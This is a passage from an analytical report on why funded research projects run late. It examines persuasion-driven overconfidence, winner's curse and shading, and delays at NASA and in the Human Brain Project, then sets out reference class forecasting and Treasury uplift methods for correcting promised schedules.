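Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people become more confident when they expect to persuade others. The experiment had these steps:

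1. 288 people took an intelligence test, which the researchers scored in randomly formed groups of four.
2. The researchers told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. The other half did not yet know about the meetings.
3. Everyone privately estimated the chance that they were in the top two of their group. The researchers paid them in a way that made an honest answer the most profitable one.

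Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so a group with no bias would have averaged 50 percent. Those who did not know about the meetings averaged 57.8 percent, and those who expected to persuade an employer averaged 62.0 percent. Expecting to persuade someone raised average overconfidence by about half, from 7.8 to 12 percentage points.

The result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out one unusually pessimistic person, so they ran the experiment again with 400 people. This time the averages were 54.4 and 60.8 percent, a larger difference and much stronger evidence.

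The extra confidence also helped people persuade. Before the meetings, the researchers gave each participant a hint about their result that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some people became more or less confident by chance. Each percentage point of extra confidence raised the employers' ratings by about 0.3 points. The odds that participants stated aloud and the way they behaved contributed about equally to this effect. In a separate version, employers first took a short course in spotting lies, and extra confidence brought no detectable advantage.

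In another experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news. An applicant might come to believe an optimistic schedule in the same way, by asking advice from a colleague who always finishes quickly.

In these brief tasks, participants judged their own test results, not the length of a project. We can't use an effect of four to six percentage points on such a judgement to estimate how many years competition might take off a research schedule. But the experiments show that an incentive to persuade can change what people sincerely believe, even when they are paid to answer accurately in private.

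For schedules, this means including an earlier estimate when calculating the overrun factor. Suppose an applicant who hasn't yet heard about a grant expects a project to take eight years. While preparing the proposal, the applicant comes to believe that six years will be enough. The applicant then promises to finish in four, and the work takes ten.

actual / promised = (actual / first belief) × (first belief / later belief) × (later belief / promised)

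10 / 4 = (10 / 8) × (8 / 6) × (6 / 4) = 1.25 × 1.33 × 1.5 = 2.5

The first ratio measures ordinary error, the second measures how much the applicant's belief changed while preparing to persuade the foundation, and the third measures shading. If researchers surveyed the applicant confidentially on the day of submission, they would find a private estimate of six years. They would correctly attribute a factor of 1.5 to strategic misrepresentation, but would count the other two ratios together as optimism.

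The distinction affects what a funder should do. Better forecasting methods might help with the first ratio but do little about the second if applicants have a reason to ignore the forecasts. Rewarding short promises less could reduce both the second and the third. An applicant whose belief has shifted isn't lying, so an accusation of dishonesty would be unfair and useless.

### Tests that could separate the causes

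An outside researcher could confidentially ask applicants, in the week they submit, for the date by which they think they have a 50% chance of a result, assuming the project succeeds. The question should cover the same work and budget as the proposal. The researcher would keep individual answers private and show the funder only averages. If the confidential estimates are longer than the promised schedules, applicants are knowingly promising results sooner than they expect them.

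A test with about 25 applicants would usually be enough to detect confidential estimates that are 25 percent longer, on average, than the schedules in their proposals. Detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 140 applicants. Both figures assume that the natural logarithm of the ratio between the confidential and proposed durations has a standard deviation of 0.4 across applicants.

Applicants may not trust a promise of confidentiality, so the researcher could have each one roll a die in secret before answering whether they expect to take longer than they promised. Those who roll a 1 say yes, those who roll a 6 say no, and everyone else tells the truth. Nobody can tell whether the die determined a particular "yes", but the researcher can still estimate how many applicants expect to take longer. If 60 percent say yes, the true share is about (0.60 − 1/6) / (4/6), or 65 percent. This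 method needs more applicants than asking directly, and it does not measure how many years they cut from their schedules.

**Comparing funded and rejected proposals.** The foundation could ask independent experts to estimate how long each proposed project would take, without showing them the promised dates. Dividing the experts' estimate by the promised duration gives an expected overrun factor for each proposal, including those that nobody will carry out. The table applies this to the competition between ten equally slow projects, assuming the experts correctly estimate 10 years for each.

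| | Winner | Nine losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants promise their honest, unbiased estimates | 1.85 | 0.93 |
| Every promise is a third shorter than that | 2.8 | 1.4 |

If the winner's curse were the only cause, the winner's promised schedule would be too short and the losers' would be slightly too long. If the losers' schedules are also too short, something besides the funder's choice must have shortened them. The cause could be optimism, shading or the tendency of optimists to apply, and the confidential estimates would help show which.

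Experts will make mistakes, and they may share the applicants' optimism. The foundation could check their judgments against the outcomes of rejected projects that later found money elsewhere. This would be useful, but the sample would not be fair, because those projects are probably better than the average rejected project.

**Estimates before and after an award.** An applicant who promised four years but expected six can safely admit it after receiving the money. The researcher could repeat the confidential question a month after the decision and look at the team's first internal work plan. If the plan has grown from four years to six with no change in the work or the budget, that suggests the applicant doubted the promise all along. A sincere optimist would still expect four years and would extend the schedule only as problems appeared.

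Rejected applicants should answer the same question. They no longer have a reason to defend the short schedule to that foundation, and they haven't learned anything from starting the work. If both groups give longer estimates than they gave in confidence a month earlier, their beliefs may have shifted while they were trying to persuade the foundation and then shifted back. If only the funded applicants give longer estimates, they may have discovered a difficulty while hiring staff or ordering equipment.

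The causes should leave different traces in the three tests:

| Cause | Confidential estimate at submission | Promises in rejected proposals | Private estimate just after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Same as the promise | Too short | Unchanged |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Longer than the promise | Too short | Unchanged, but winners' work plans grow |
| Winner's curse | Same as the promise | Right or slightly too long | Mostly unchanged |
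| Belief changed by the incentive | Same as the promise | Too short | May lengthen |

Optimism and a belief changed by the incentive are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases applicants believe the dates they submit. The foundation could separate them by telling a random half of applicants, before they start writing, that reviewers will not see the promised dates. If the confidential estimates in that half are longer, competition was changing what applicants believed. If only the submitted dates are later, applicants were changing their dates to compete without changing their beliefs.

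## How late do funded research projects run?

In three historical studies, NASA missions took on average between 1.2 and 1.6 times as long as planned. A few well-known projects have taken more than twice as long. Most of these figures compare the outcome with a plan NASA drew up after approving the project, so they exclude any delay that appeared between the original proposal and that plan.

### Which date counts as the promise

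Dragonfly is a drone-like aircraft that NASA plans to fly on Saturn's moon Titan. When NASA selected it over 11 other proposals in June 2019, launch was planned for April 2026. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Dragonfly Project* (2025), launch is now planned for July 2028. The length of the delay depends on which earlier plan one compares this date with.

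| Starting point | Launch date at that point | Promised duration | Duration to July 2028 | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, June 2019 | April 2026 | 82 months | 109 months | 1.33 |
| Approval to continue, January 2022 | June 2027 | 65 months | 78 months | 1.20 |
| Formal baseline, April 2024 | July 2028 | 51 months | 51 months | 1.00 |

NASA sets a project's baseline, the official date for judging its performance, only after engineers finish a preliminary design. *NASA* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's annual assessment of NASA's major projects, measures delays from that baseline and therefore lists Dragonfly as having none.

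The auditors blame most of Dragonfly's delay on NASA's management, which ordered four new plans in four years for reasons that included the pandemic, supply problems, a change of rocket, inflation and a shortage of money. In September 2020, for example, NASA moved the launch to January 2027 because it could not fully fund the original plan. An applicant's optimism or exaggeration would not explain that kind of delay.

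How late a project runs also depends on whether we measure to its launch or to its first scientific results. Dragonfly's launch has slipped, but so far this has not delayed the data scientists expect from Titan. NASA still expects the spacecraft to arrive in 2034, as it announced in 2019, because a more powerful rocket will shorten the journey.

NASA sometimes replaces a project's baseline schedule when the project falls far behind, which makes it look less late. GAO gives both the original and revised dates for four recent cases.

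| Project | Original date | Replacement date | Actual or latest date | Late against original | Late against replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet supersonic aircraft | January 2022 | October 2024 | October 2025 | 45 months | 12 months |
| NISAR radar satellite | September 2022 | October 2024 | July 2025 | 34 months | 9 months |
| Orion crew capsule | April 2023 | May 2024 | April 2026 | 36 months | 23 months |
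| Solar electric propulsion | December 2024 | October 2028 | January 2029 | 49 months | 3 months |

The average delay is 41 months against the original dates and 12 months against the replacement dates. GAO uses the original baselines for its totals, but a funder that kept only the latest agreed schedule would see only the 12-month delay.

Choosing a start date can be just as hard. Gravity Probe B, a satellite that tested Einstein's theory of gravity, launched in 2004 after 40 years of continuous development. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) notes that one major study counted the satellite's development from 1994, by which time NASA had spent $128 million on it.

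### Reduced goals and cancelled projects

A project can also finish closer to its planned date or budget by doing less. The 2010 review compares three studies that put the cost growth of the Chandra X-ray telescope at 194 percent, 5 percent and minus 2 percent. The first covered the project from its start until 1992, before NASA reduced the telescope's scope. The other two covered only design and development. The smaller figures don't show how much the original telescope would have cost, and a schedule can mislead in the same way.

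Leaving out cancelled projects also hides delays. Suppose a foundation funds ten projects, each promising a result in four years. Six finish, after 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 years. The foundation cancels the other four, still unfinished, after eight years.

- Among the six finished projects, the average duration is 5.5 years, an overrun factor of about 1.4.
- Among all ten, the median duration is 6.5 years, a factor of about 1.6.

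To calculate the second figure, the foundation only needs to know that the four cancelled projects would have taken more than eight years. This method suits projects that ran out of time or money, but not those that stopped because an experiment disproved their central idea, since they produced an answer and may have done so early.

NASA's major projects are rarely cancelled once they have a baseline. Of the 52 that GAO lists as having left its annual assessments between 2009 and 2026, three were cancelled and the rest launched or met some other goal. Long-shot research projects fail far more often, so leaving out the unfinished ones would distort their record more.

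Some projects are also stopped before their delays are officially recorded. In February 2026 NASA stopped work on an upgraded version of its Moon rocket and its launch tower. GAO's table lists both with no delay, although the tower's contractor was behind schedule. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026) reports that auditors found large cost increases and extended timelines for cancelled hardware from Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon.

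### NASA's major projects

GAO's 2026 assessment covers 18 projects in development, each with an expected lifetime cost above $250 million. Together they are 14 years behind their original baselines, an average of about nine months each. But the median delay is zero. Twelve projects report no delay, one finished three months early, and five are between seven months and about four years late.

Many of the projects with zero delay could still run late. Two had only just set their baselines, and GAO says new projects are unlikely to report delays in their first year. Four of the 18 finished during the review. One was the early project, a satellite that studies the edge of the solar system, and the other three were the aircraft, the radar satellite and the crew capsule in the table above, all nearly three years late or more. Four projects are too few to give a reliable average, but their outcomes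 look much worse than the forecasts for the unfinished projects.

The combined delay also changes when projects join or leave the list. It grew by 11 months in the latest year because two projects that were ahead of schedule left, even though the projects made up a month overall. Next year the three late finishers will leave. They account for about 9.5 years of delay, so the total will fall sharply even if work doesn't speed up.

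The baseline date also includes spare time, because NASA adds reserves to the project manager's own deadline. A rule about confidence levels affects how much it adds. For example, GAO counts the Roman Space Telescope as seven months late because its official commitment moved from the original baseline of October 2026 to May 2027. But in July 2026 the team was aiming to launch in August, two months before the original date.

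GAO leaves one of NASA's longest delays out of its total because the programme, which develops spacecraft to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, never set a baseline. NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX for the work in September 2014. SpaceX was due to be ready in April 2017 but wasn't until November 2020, an overrun factor of about 2.4. Boeing was due in August 2017, and GAO's latest date for it was fall 2026, which would make its factor about 4.1.

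These two companies had competed for their contracts, so they had a reason to promise early dates. But competition alone can't explain why they finished years apart after starting at the same time and working to the same customer's requirements.

#### Time and cost in older missions

An early GAO assessment, summarised in the National Space Society's *Government Accountability Office released NASA Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects*, found significant cost or schedule growth in 10 of 13 NASA projects. Those ten had an average launch delay of 11 months, measured from baselines only two or three years old. GAO warned that the figures left out some cost growth from before the latest baseline.

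The National Research Council's 2010 review brings together several earlier studies. Three of them give both time and cost as percentages.

| Number of missions | Average schedule growth | Average cost growth |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22% | 27% |
| 10 | 36% | 76% |
| 25 | 56% | 68% |

The three studies examined different missions and did not all measure growth in the same way. The ten-mission study focused on optimism in early conceptual designs. Growth is generally larger when the first estimate is made earlier, as one would expect if the earliest promises are the least realistic. Some missions appear in more than one study, so averaging the three figures would count them more than once.

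Cost grew more than time in all three studies, so a funder should not use a cost overrun to estimate a delay. The Hubble Space Telescope is an extreme example. In 1977 NASA estimated that it would finish developing Hubble in 1983 for $200 million. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, development took two years longer and cost about $1.2 billion. The cost was six times the estimate, but the development time was only 1.3 times the estimate. Hubble did not launch until 1990, largely because NASA grounded the space shuttle after the Challenger disaster in 1986.

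Overruns are also concentrated in a few projects, which averages don't show. In the 40-mission study, about half of the missions had cost growth below 15 percent, and 11 accounted for 80 percent of the total dollar growth. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found a similar pattern in more recent projects. Of 53 that were finished or nearly finished, 30 stayed below the 15 percent threshold for reporting an overrun to Congress, while three Artemis projects accounted for almost half of the extra cost. These figures measure cost, but the latest delays GAO reported are also concentrated in a few projects.

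### The James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope is NASA's best-known late project. In 2009 the agency planned to launch it in 2014. It launched in December 2021, so the wait was more than twelve years instead of about five, or about 2.5 times as long as planned.

As with Dragonfly, how late Webb was depends on the starting point. It launched 14 years after the 2007 date NASA had hoped for in the late 1990s, but only three years after the October 2018 date set in a new plan in 2011. The new plan seemed to work for a while. Congress had separated Webb's budget from the rest of NASA's astrophysics and watched the project closely, and before the later delays the American Institute of Physics reported that it had stayed on schedule and on budget since then.

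Optimism probably contributed to the Webb telescope's delays. NASA's auditors described a culture of optimism across the agency, and an independent board that reviewed the project in 2018 listed excessive optimism among the causes. But the board also found avoidable human errors during assembly and testing, and the pandemic later slowed the work. Money was another problem. An earlier independent review had warned that postponing work can double or triple its overall cost, because other tasks depend on it.

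NASA commissioned Webb itself rather than choosing it from rival teams' proposals, so competition between proposals can't explain the telescope's schedule. Its supporters still had to compete with other projects for NASA's budget, which gave them some reason to make it look affordable. They also had less to fear from a delay than most applicants do. Staff expected NASA to find extra money, and they believed later success would make people forget a delay, an attitude they called "Hubble Psychology".

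### Missions chosen by competition

NASA's competed missions are its closest equivalent to research grants. A scientist, usually from a university, leads a team that submits a proposal, and reviewers compare it with others. NASA typically pays two or three teams to develop their plans further before it picks one. It usually sets a strict limit on the costs that the lead scientist controls.

The National Research Council's *Principal-Investigator-Led Missions in the Space Sciences* (2006) gives planned and actual launch dates for missions in two such programmes, Discovery and Explorer, and for six missions that NASA commissioned directly. Comparing the dates gives these delays:

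| Missions | Number | Launched in the planned month | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 8 | 5 | 3 months | 12 months |
| Explorer | 5 | 0 | 12 months | 19 months |
| Both competed programmes | 13 | 5 | 6.5 months | 19 months |
| Commissioned by NASA | 6 | 4 | 6.5 months | 20 months |

Competed and commissioned missions were equally late on average. Without the first two Discovery missions, which NASA ran in an earlier style, the competed average rises to 7.7 months. There are too few missions for a difference of about a month to mean much.

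Competition may still affect schedules. The planned dates come from each mission's confirmation review, which takes place after NASA has selected the mission and the team has worked on the design. If a team proposed too short a schedule to win selection and corrected it before the review, the table would not show it. The comparison shows only that competed missions kept to their confirmed schedules about as well as the others did.

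A fixed launch window seems to have mattered more than competition. The four commissioned missions that launched on time were all going to Mars, and most Discovery missions also had to launch when their targets were in the right position. These 12 missions launched an average of two months late. The other seven, mostly satellites and telescopes that could wait, launched an average of 14 months late.

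A project with a fixed launch window may go over budget instead of running late. The Mars Exploration Rovers launched on time in 2003 because NASA spent more to meet the date, and their development cost rose by 35 percent. A funder looking only at launch dates would think the original plan had been realistic.

The Explorer missions were late for quite different reasons:

- **RHESSI**, which observed the Sun, was on schedule until a faulty vibration test damaged it. Problems with its rocket then delayed it further, and it launched 19 months late. Neither optimism nor competition explains this.
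- **GALEX**, an ultraviolet telescope, was also 19 months late. Its team had to make exceptionally large detectors of a kind nobody had flown before, so even an honest estimate could easily have been wrong.
- **Swift**, which detects bursts of gamma rays, was 14 months late. To save time, its team built the main detector before it had finished testing the prototype. Some parts then proved vulnerable to radiation, and the team had to take apart all 256 modules to replace them.

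Swift's problem shows that an unrealistically short schedule can itself delay a project. Without the pressure to save time, the team might have found the faulty parts in the prototype. If so, the promised schedule caused part of the final delay, whatever the reason for promising it.

In its 2010 review, the National Research Council concluded that the system "incentivizes overly optimistic expectations regarding cost and schedule". This is a judgement about how missions win approval, and the launch-date data start too late to confirm it.

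### Clinical trials and ordinary grants

Clinical trials also provide evidence, because their proposals normally state how many patients they will recruit and by when. A 2006 review by McDonald and colleagues covered more than 100 publicly funded British trials that recruited patients between 1994 and 2002. Only 31 percent reached their original recruitment target, and 53 percent received an extension. Sully and colleagues repeated the review in 2013 with 73 later trials, of which 55 percent reached their original target.

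These percentages do not translate directly into overrun factors. Suppose a trial plans to recruit 600 patients in 30 months, or 20 a month, but manages only 12 a month. It would need 50 months to reach its target, an overrun factor of 1.67. If the funder closes recruitment after ten extra months, the trial ends at 40 months with 480 patients, a fifth short of its target, and its recorded overrun factor is only 1.33.

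Researchers have run thousands of trials, yet most of those in the earlier review missed their targets. Doctors commonly overestimate how many suitable patients they will find, which may reflect optimism. Forecasting more patients per month also makes a trial look cheaper and faster, so competition could also explain the overestimates, and recruitment records alone can't separate the two explanations.

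For ordinary grants, the nearest equivalent to a schedule overrun is a no-cost extension, which gives researchers more time but no more money. The NIH and the NSF let most grant holders extend a grant once, by up to a year, without asking for approval. A full year's extension makes a typical three-year grant last 1.33 times as long as planned.

However, counting extensions would be a poor way to measure lateness. A team might request an extension because its experiments are behind, but also because a new employee started late or money is left over. A team that leaves promised work for its next grant would look punctual, as it would under any fixed term.

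### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was a long shot. In July 2009 its future leader, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told a TED conference in Oxford that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. He already led the Blue Brain Project, which was building a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat brain.

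The European Commission then opened a competition for research projects that could each receive about a billion euros over ten years. It chose six finalists and paid them to develop their plans. In January 2013 it announced two winners, Markram's project and one on the material graphene.

The winning proposal was more cautious than the talk. It offered computing facilities for brain research, medicine and new kinds of computer, and made simulating the whole human brain a longer-term aim. But the simulation attracted the most attention, and many people judged the project by it.

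Work began in October 2013. In July 2014 a decision to remove a part of the project that studied thinking and behaviour prompted hundreds of neuroscientists to sign an open letter to the Commission. They objected to the project's narrow approach and its management, and many thought it was too early to attempt a simulation on that scale. A mediator's report in 2015 supported many of the criticisms. The project replaced its small leadership group, which had included Markram, and concentrated on tools and data that other researchers could use.

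When the project ended in September 2023, it had cost about 600 million euros. It produced detailed digital maps of the human brain, computers modelled on nerve cells, and an online research platform called EBRAINS, but it had not simulated a human brain. In 2015 Blue Brain published a model of about 31,000 nerve cells from a rat, while a human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many.

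The Human Brain Project's overrun factor depends on which goal is used to measure it. The project ran for its planned ten years, which gives a factor of 1.0. Measured against Markram's promise of a simulated brain by 2019, the factor was more than 1.4 when the project closed, and its upper limit is unknown because the promise had not been met.

Optimism fits the original date best. Markram named the date before the competition opened, so he can't have chosen it to beat the other finalists. Other neuroscientists, who knew about as much about the brain, thought the goal was premature. This resembles the comparison between people who take on a project and people who decline it, although some of the critics also wanted a share of the same research money. But Markram gave the date in a public talk in 2009, when he already needed funding for brain simulation, so it may differ from his private estimate.

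Competition could explain what happened next. The Commission wanted ambitious projects with a visionary goal and offered an enormous prize to very few winners. A team that described the simulated brain as fifty years away would probably have been less likely to win. The contest could therefore have rewarded a bold goal even if everyone on the team believed in it. There is no public record that the team privately expected the work to take longer, so the case does not establish strategic misrepresentation.

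Other causes explain much of the disruption after 2013. The argument over management took up time, the change of goals moved effort away from simulation, and the project received far less than a billion euros. These problems don't show that the original schedule was realistic, because even a well-run, fully funded project might have been decades away from simulating a human brain.

### Overrun factors compared

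The table includes the military satellites from Chaplain's testimony and counts from the earliest starting point that allows a calculation. No figure comes from comparing a set of original proposals with their results. The closest are the figures for Dragonfly, counted from the day NASA chose its proposal, and for the two crew spacecraft, counted from the original contracts.

| Project or group | Overrun factor | Promise used | Measured from the original proposal? |
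|---|---|---|---|
| 40 NASA missions | 1.22 on average | Agency estimate | No |
| 10 NASA missions | 1.36 on average | Early design estimate | No |
| 25 NASA missions | 1.56 on average | Agency estimate | No |
| 4 military satellite programmes | 1.2 to 2.0, unfinished in 2009 | Estimate at the start | No |
| Hubble, to end of development | 1.3 | 1977 estimate | No |
| James Webb | About 2.5 | 2009 plan | No |
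| Dragonfly | 1.33, forecast | Date at selection | Nearly |
| SpaceX crew spacecraft | 2.4 | Original contract | Nearly |
| Boeing crew spacecraft | 4.1, forecast | Original contract | Nearly |
| Simulated human brain | More than 1.4 by 2023, not achieved | Markram's 2009 talk | No, the talk came first |

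## How much should a funder lengthen a promised schedule?

A funder can correct a promised schedule by comparing it with how long similar projects took. How much to lengthen it depends on how much those projects varied and how reliable applicants' estimates are. In an example with invented figures, a promise of 4 years becomes a realistic estimate of 6.3 years, or 7.3 if applicants also deliberately understate their schedules.

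### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns Kahneman and Tversky's external approach into a procedure. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, describes three steps, which the foundation could apply to the proposed deception detector:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, large enough to be informative but narrow enough for the projects to be comparable.
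2. Work out the distribution of their results, for example by calculating each project's overrun factor and sorting the factors from lowest to highest.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution and read off a forecast.

Suppose ten comparable projects had overrun factors of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6 and 3.5. The median is 1.5, so the foundation should read a four-year promise as six years, an uplift of 50 percent. Eight of the ten projects had a factor of 2.1 or less, so 8.4 years would be a safer estimate.

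The best figure depends on the decision. If a result is useful only within 5 years, the foundation should use the share of projects with a factor of 1.25 or less, which gives a 40 percent chance of having the result in time. For the total cost of many grants, the mean of 1.72 is better than the median because a few very late projects add a lot to it. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, recommend the mean for this reason when a government department sets reserves for a large portfolio.

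Park reports that Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method works when people misrepresent their plans. Flyvbjerg expected little benefit where political and economic motives were the main cause of bad forecasts. Kahneman thought the method would still help if an independent body made the forecast, because past results would replace the promoter's claims.

Both can be right, depending on which numbers the forecaster uses. If similar projects took 10 years and the foundation forecasts 10, the applicant can't change the forecast by understating the time needed. If the foundation multiplies the promised time by 1.5, an applicant who promises 3 years instead of 4 cuts the forecast from 6 years to 4.5.

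### Combining the record with the promise

A forecast that ignores the promise also ignores whatever the applicant knows about the project. A Bayesian correction uses both the record and the promise, and gives more weight to the more reliable one. Suppose that:

- similar projects took a median of 10 years, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms
- applicants' honest estimates are too long as often as too short, and their errors also have a standard deviation of 0.4
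- the applicant promises 4 years.

The weight on the applicant's estimate is the variance of past durations divided by the sum of the two variances:

w = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.5

The corrected median is a weighted average in logarithms. With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the two figures:

10^0.5 × 4^0.5 = √40 ≈ 6.3 years

The remaining uncertainty is smaller than before, because two sources of information are better than one:

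√(1 / (1/0.4² + 1/0.4²)) ≈ 0.28

Now suppose the foundation needs the detector within 5 years. If it takes the promise at face value, with a spread of 0.4, the chance of a result in time is

Φ(ln(5/4) / 0.4) = Φ(0.56) ≈ 71%

After the correction, the chance is

Φ(ln(5/6.3) / 0.28) = Φ(−0.83) ≈ 20%

If applicants also promise 25 percent less time than they expect to need, a promise of 4 years implies a private estimate of 4 / 0.75 = 5.3 years. The corrected median is then √(10 × 5.3) ≈ 7.3 years, and the chance of meeting the deadline is Φ(−1.34), or about 9 percent.

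The table also shows the project's expected value, using the earlier payoffs of 100 units for a timely detector and 10 for a late one, and a one-in-ten chance of success.

| How the foundation reads the promise | Median | Chance of a result within 5 years, if the project succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 4.0 years | 71% | 7.4 |
| Corrected | 6.3 years | 20% | 2.8 |
| Corrected, with 25 percent shading | 7.3 years | 9% | 1.8 |

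The duller project was worth 5, so the first correction alone changes the foundation's choice. The foundation doesn't need to know whether this applicant deliberately understated the schedule.

The reliability of applicants' estimates matters more here. If their errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate would get 80 percent of the weight. The corrected median would be 4.8 years and the chance of meeting the deadline would be 59 percent, so the long shot would still be the better choice. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the median would be 8.3 years and the chance would be 8 percent.

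This calculation allows for the winner's curse. If the inputs are right, the corrected forecast is right on average for every promise, including the shortest, so a funder who picks the shortest should expect no further delay. The calculation also covers people who apply only because their estimates are short, provided that the 0.4 describes the errors of everyone who considered the project, not just those who applied. Shading and any optimism that all applicants share need a separate correction, because they shorten every promise.

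### Correcting twice for the same error

A funder that uses overrun factors from its own past grants should not add separate corrections for selection, optimism and shading. The overrun factors already include these effects because they compare promises with results.

Suppose the winner's curse typically makes the foundation's projects take 1.2 times as long as promised, optimism multiplies that by 1.25, and shading multiplies it by 1.33. Together they make projects take about 2 times as long as promised (1.2 × 1.25 × 1.33). The foundation can't see each cause's effect separately, but its records show the typical overall factor of 2, so it should read a four-year promise as eight years. If its staff then correct separately for each cause, they will double the forecast again, to 16 years.

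Anyone who adds a further uplift for dishonesty to an official correction for "optimism bias" counts the dishonesty twice, and the correction's name makes this mistake easy. Park notes that the UK Treasury uses the term for the whole gap between estimates and results, whatever its cause. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) lists strategic misrepresentation and economic incentives among the possible causes of the errors that its uplifts correct. Homes England, the government's housing agency, lets reference class forecasts replace general uplifts if analysts can show that the forecasts are accurate.

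Double counting can also happen when an estimate already includes spare time or money. De Reyck and colleagues compared the 3 percent cost uplift in existing guidance for British roads at the final approval stage with the 22 percent suggested by the department's new data. The figures probably differ because planners applied the 3 percent to estimates that already allowed for risks and the 22 percent to estimates that did not. A foundation should similarly check whether the schedules in its records included spare time before applying their overrun factors to a proposal that includes it.

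Past factors also depend on how the funder chose its projects. In the earlier example of ten honest applicants, picking the shortest promise gave a factor of 1.85, while picking at random would have given about 1. A funder that stops favouring short schedules should therefore expect smaller overruns than it has had in the past.

### When an uplift changes the choice

Applying the same uplift to every schedule doesn't change which project looks fastest. With an uplift of 50 percent, promises of 4 and 5 years become 6 and 7.5. The Bayesian correction also preserves the order if the projects belong to the same reference class and their estimates are equally reliable.

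The foundation still benefits, because it now knows that both projects will probably miss a five-year deadline and could fund something else or prepare for a late result. The uplift can also change which project is worth more. A project promising 3 years would meet the deadline after the uplift, at 4.5 years, while a potentially more valuable one promising 4 would miss it.

Different uplifts for different kinds of project can change the order itself. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, guidance for British officials, gives these uplifts for the duration of building and development work:

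| Project type | Starting uplift | Target after managing risks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 1% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 3% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 2% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 54% | 10% |

Suppose one team promises an ordinary office building in 30 months and another promises a software system in 24. After the starting uplifts, the software should take longer than the building, at about 37 months compared with about 31.

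Separate uplifts for different kinds of research are useful only if the kinds really differ in how much they overrun. Suppose two kinds have the same typical overrun factor, and the natural logarithms of individual projects' factors have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the foundation has records of only five projects of each kind, the typical factors in those records will differ by chance by more than 29 percent about a third of the time. With so few records, a single uplift for both kinds may be more accurate.

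### The UK Treasury's uplifts

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the current official guide to assessing public spending proposals, requires officials to increase estimated costs and durations and reduce estimated benefits at the start of an appraisal. They should base the size of these adjustments on the average errors in their own organisation's past forecasts, or in those of similar bodies. Officials without such records can use the generic percentages in guidance from 2013, which relies on a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

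The generic method begins with a starting uplift equal to the average past overrun at an intermediate stage of planning. Officials reduce it as they deal with the causes of delay, and someone independent should verify their evidence. In the Treasury's example, planners expect a specialist hospital to take 28 months to build, and the 39 percent uplift extends this to about 39 months. Hiring experienced contractors, reusing a proven design and taking other precautions together address about 24 percent of the usual causes of overrun. This lowers the uplift to about 30 percent and the forecast to 36 months.

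HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies the same principle to cost. In one example, an infrastructure project estimated to cost £100 million begins with an uplift of £66 million. Its planners then spend £10 million on a measure that prevents a £30 million risk. They add the £10 million to the estimated cost and reduce the uplift to £36 million, because it no longer needs to cover that risk.

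Park tested how well the British approach had worked for transport costs. The average overrun was 38 percent in the 2002 study of 50 large public projects of various kinds. It was 5 percent among 39 large transport projects that the government approved after making the method mandatory in 2003. Each of these 39 budgets was meant to give its project an even chance of staying within it, and 62 percent of the projects did.

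Some of this improvement was automatic, since a project with a larger budget has a smaller overrun even if its final cost is the same. The study left out cancelled projects and cost increases that occurred before planners finished the design. Individual forecasts were still often badly wrong, with final costs ranging from 58 percent below budget to 176 percent above it. The uplifts made the average forecast much more realistic, but officials couldn't use them to predict which projects would overrun.

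The results also can't show whether schedules became more accurate, because the Department for Transport applied the method only to costs. Its 2020 update was the first to include durations. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects compiled these worldwide figures, which start from the final decision to build. The means exclude the most extreme results.

| Project type | Number | Median schedule overrun | Mean | Four-fifths of projects were at or below |
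|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 28% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 20% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 17% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 32% | 68% |
| Information technology | 1,318 | 0% | 28% | 58% |

The median information technology project in this data finished on time, but about a fifth ran more than 58 percent over schedule. A funder who used the median would add nothing to the schedule, even when a delay would be disastrous.

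The forecast also depends on the reference class. Among the 36 British information technology projects, the median overrun was 51 percent. A 24-month project would therefore get a forecast of 24 months from the worldwide data and 36 from the British data. De Reyck and colleagues recommend using British projects when there are enough of them, partly because countries define budgets differently. They also warn against discarding extreme results, since very late projects are part of the risk.

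Research on other kinds of construction generally supports the method. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and described several studies in which the method was more accurate than conventional estimates. In a study of 420 Turkish building projects, it worked best early on, while statistical models that used project details did better once the design was complete. Long-shot proposals resemble projects at that early stage, when little detailed information is available. A study of Icelandic transport found no clear reason to adopt the method, perhaps because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

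### NASA's 70 percent rule

Since 2009 NASA has required a "joint cost and schedule confidence level" for its larger projects. Unlike reference class forecasting, the method begins with the project's own plan:

1. The project team lists the remaining tasks and their costs.
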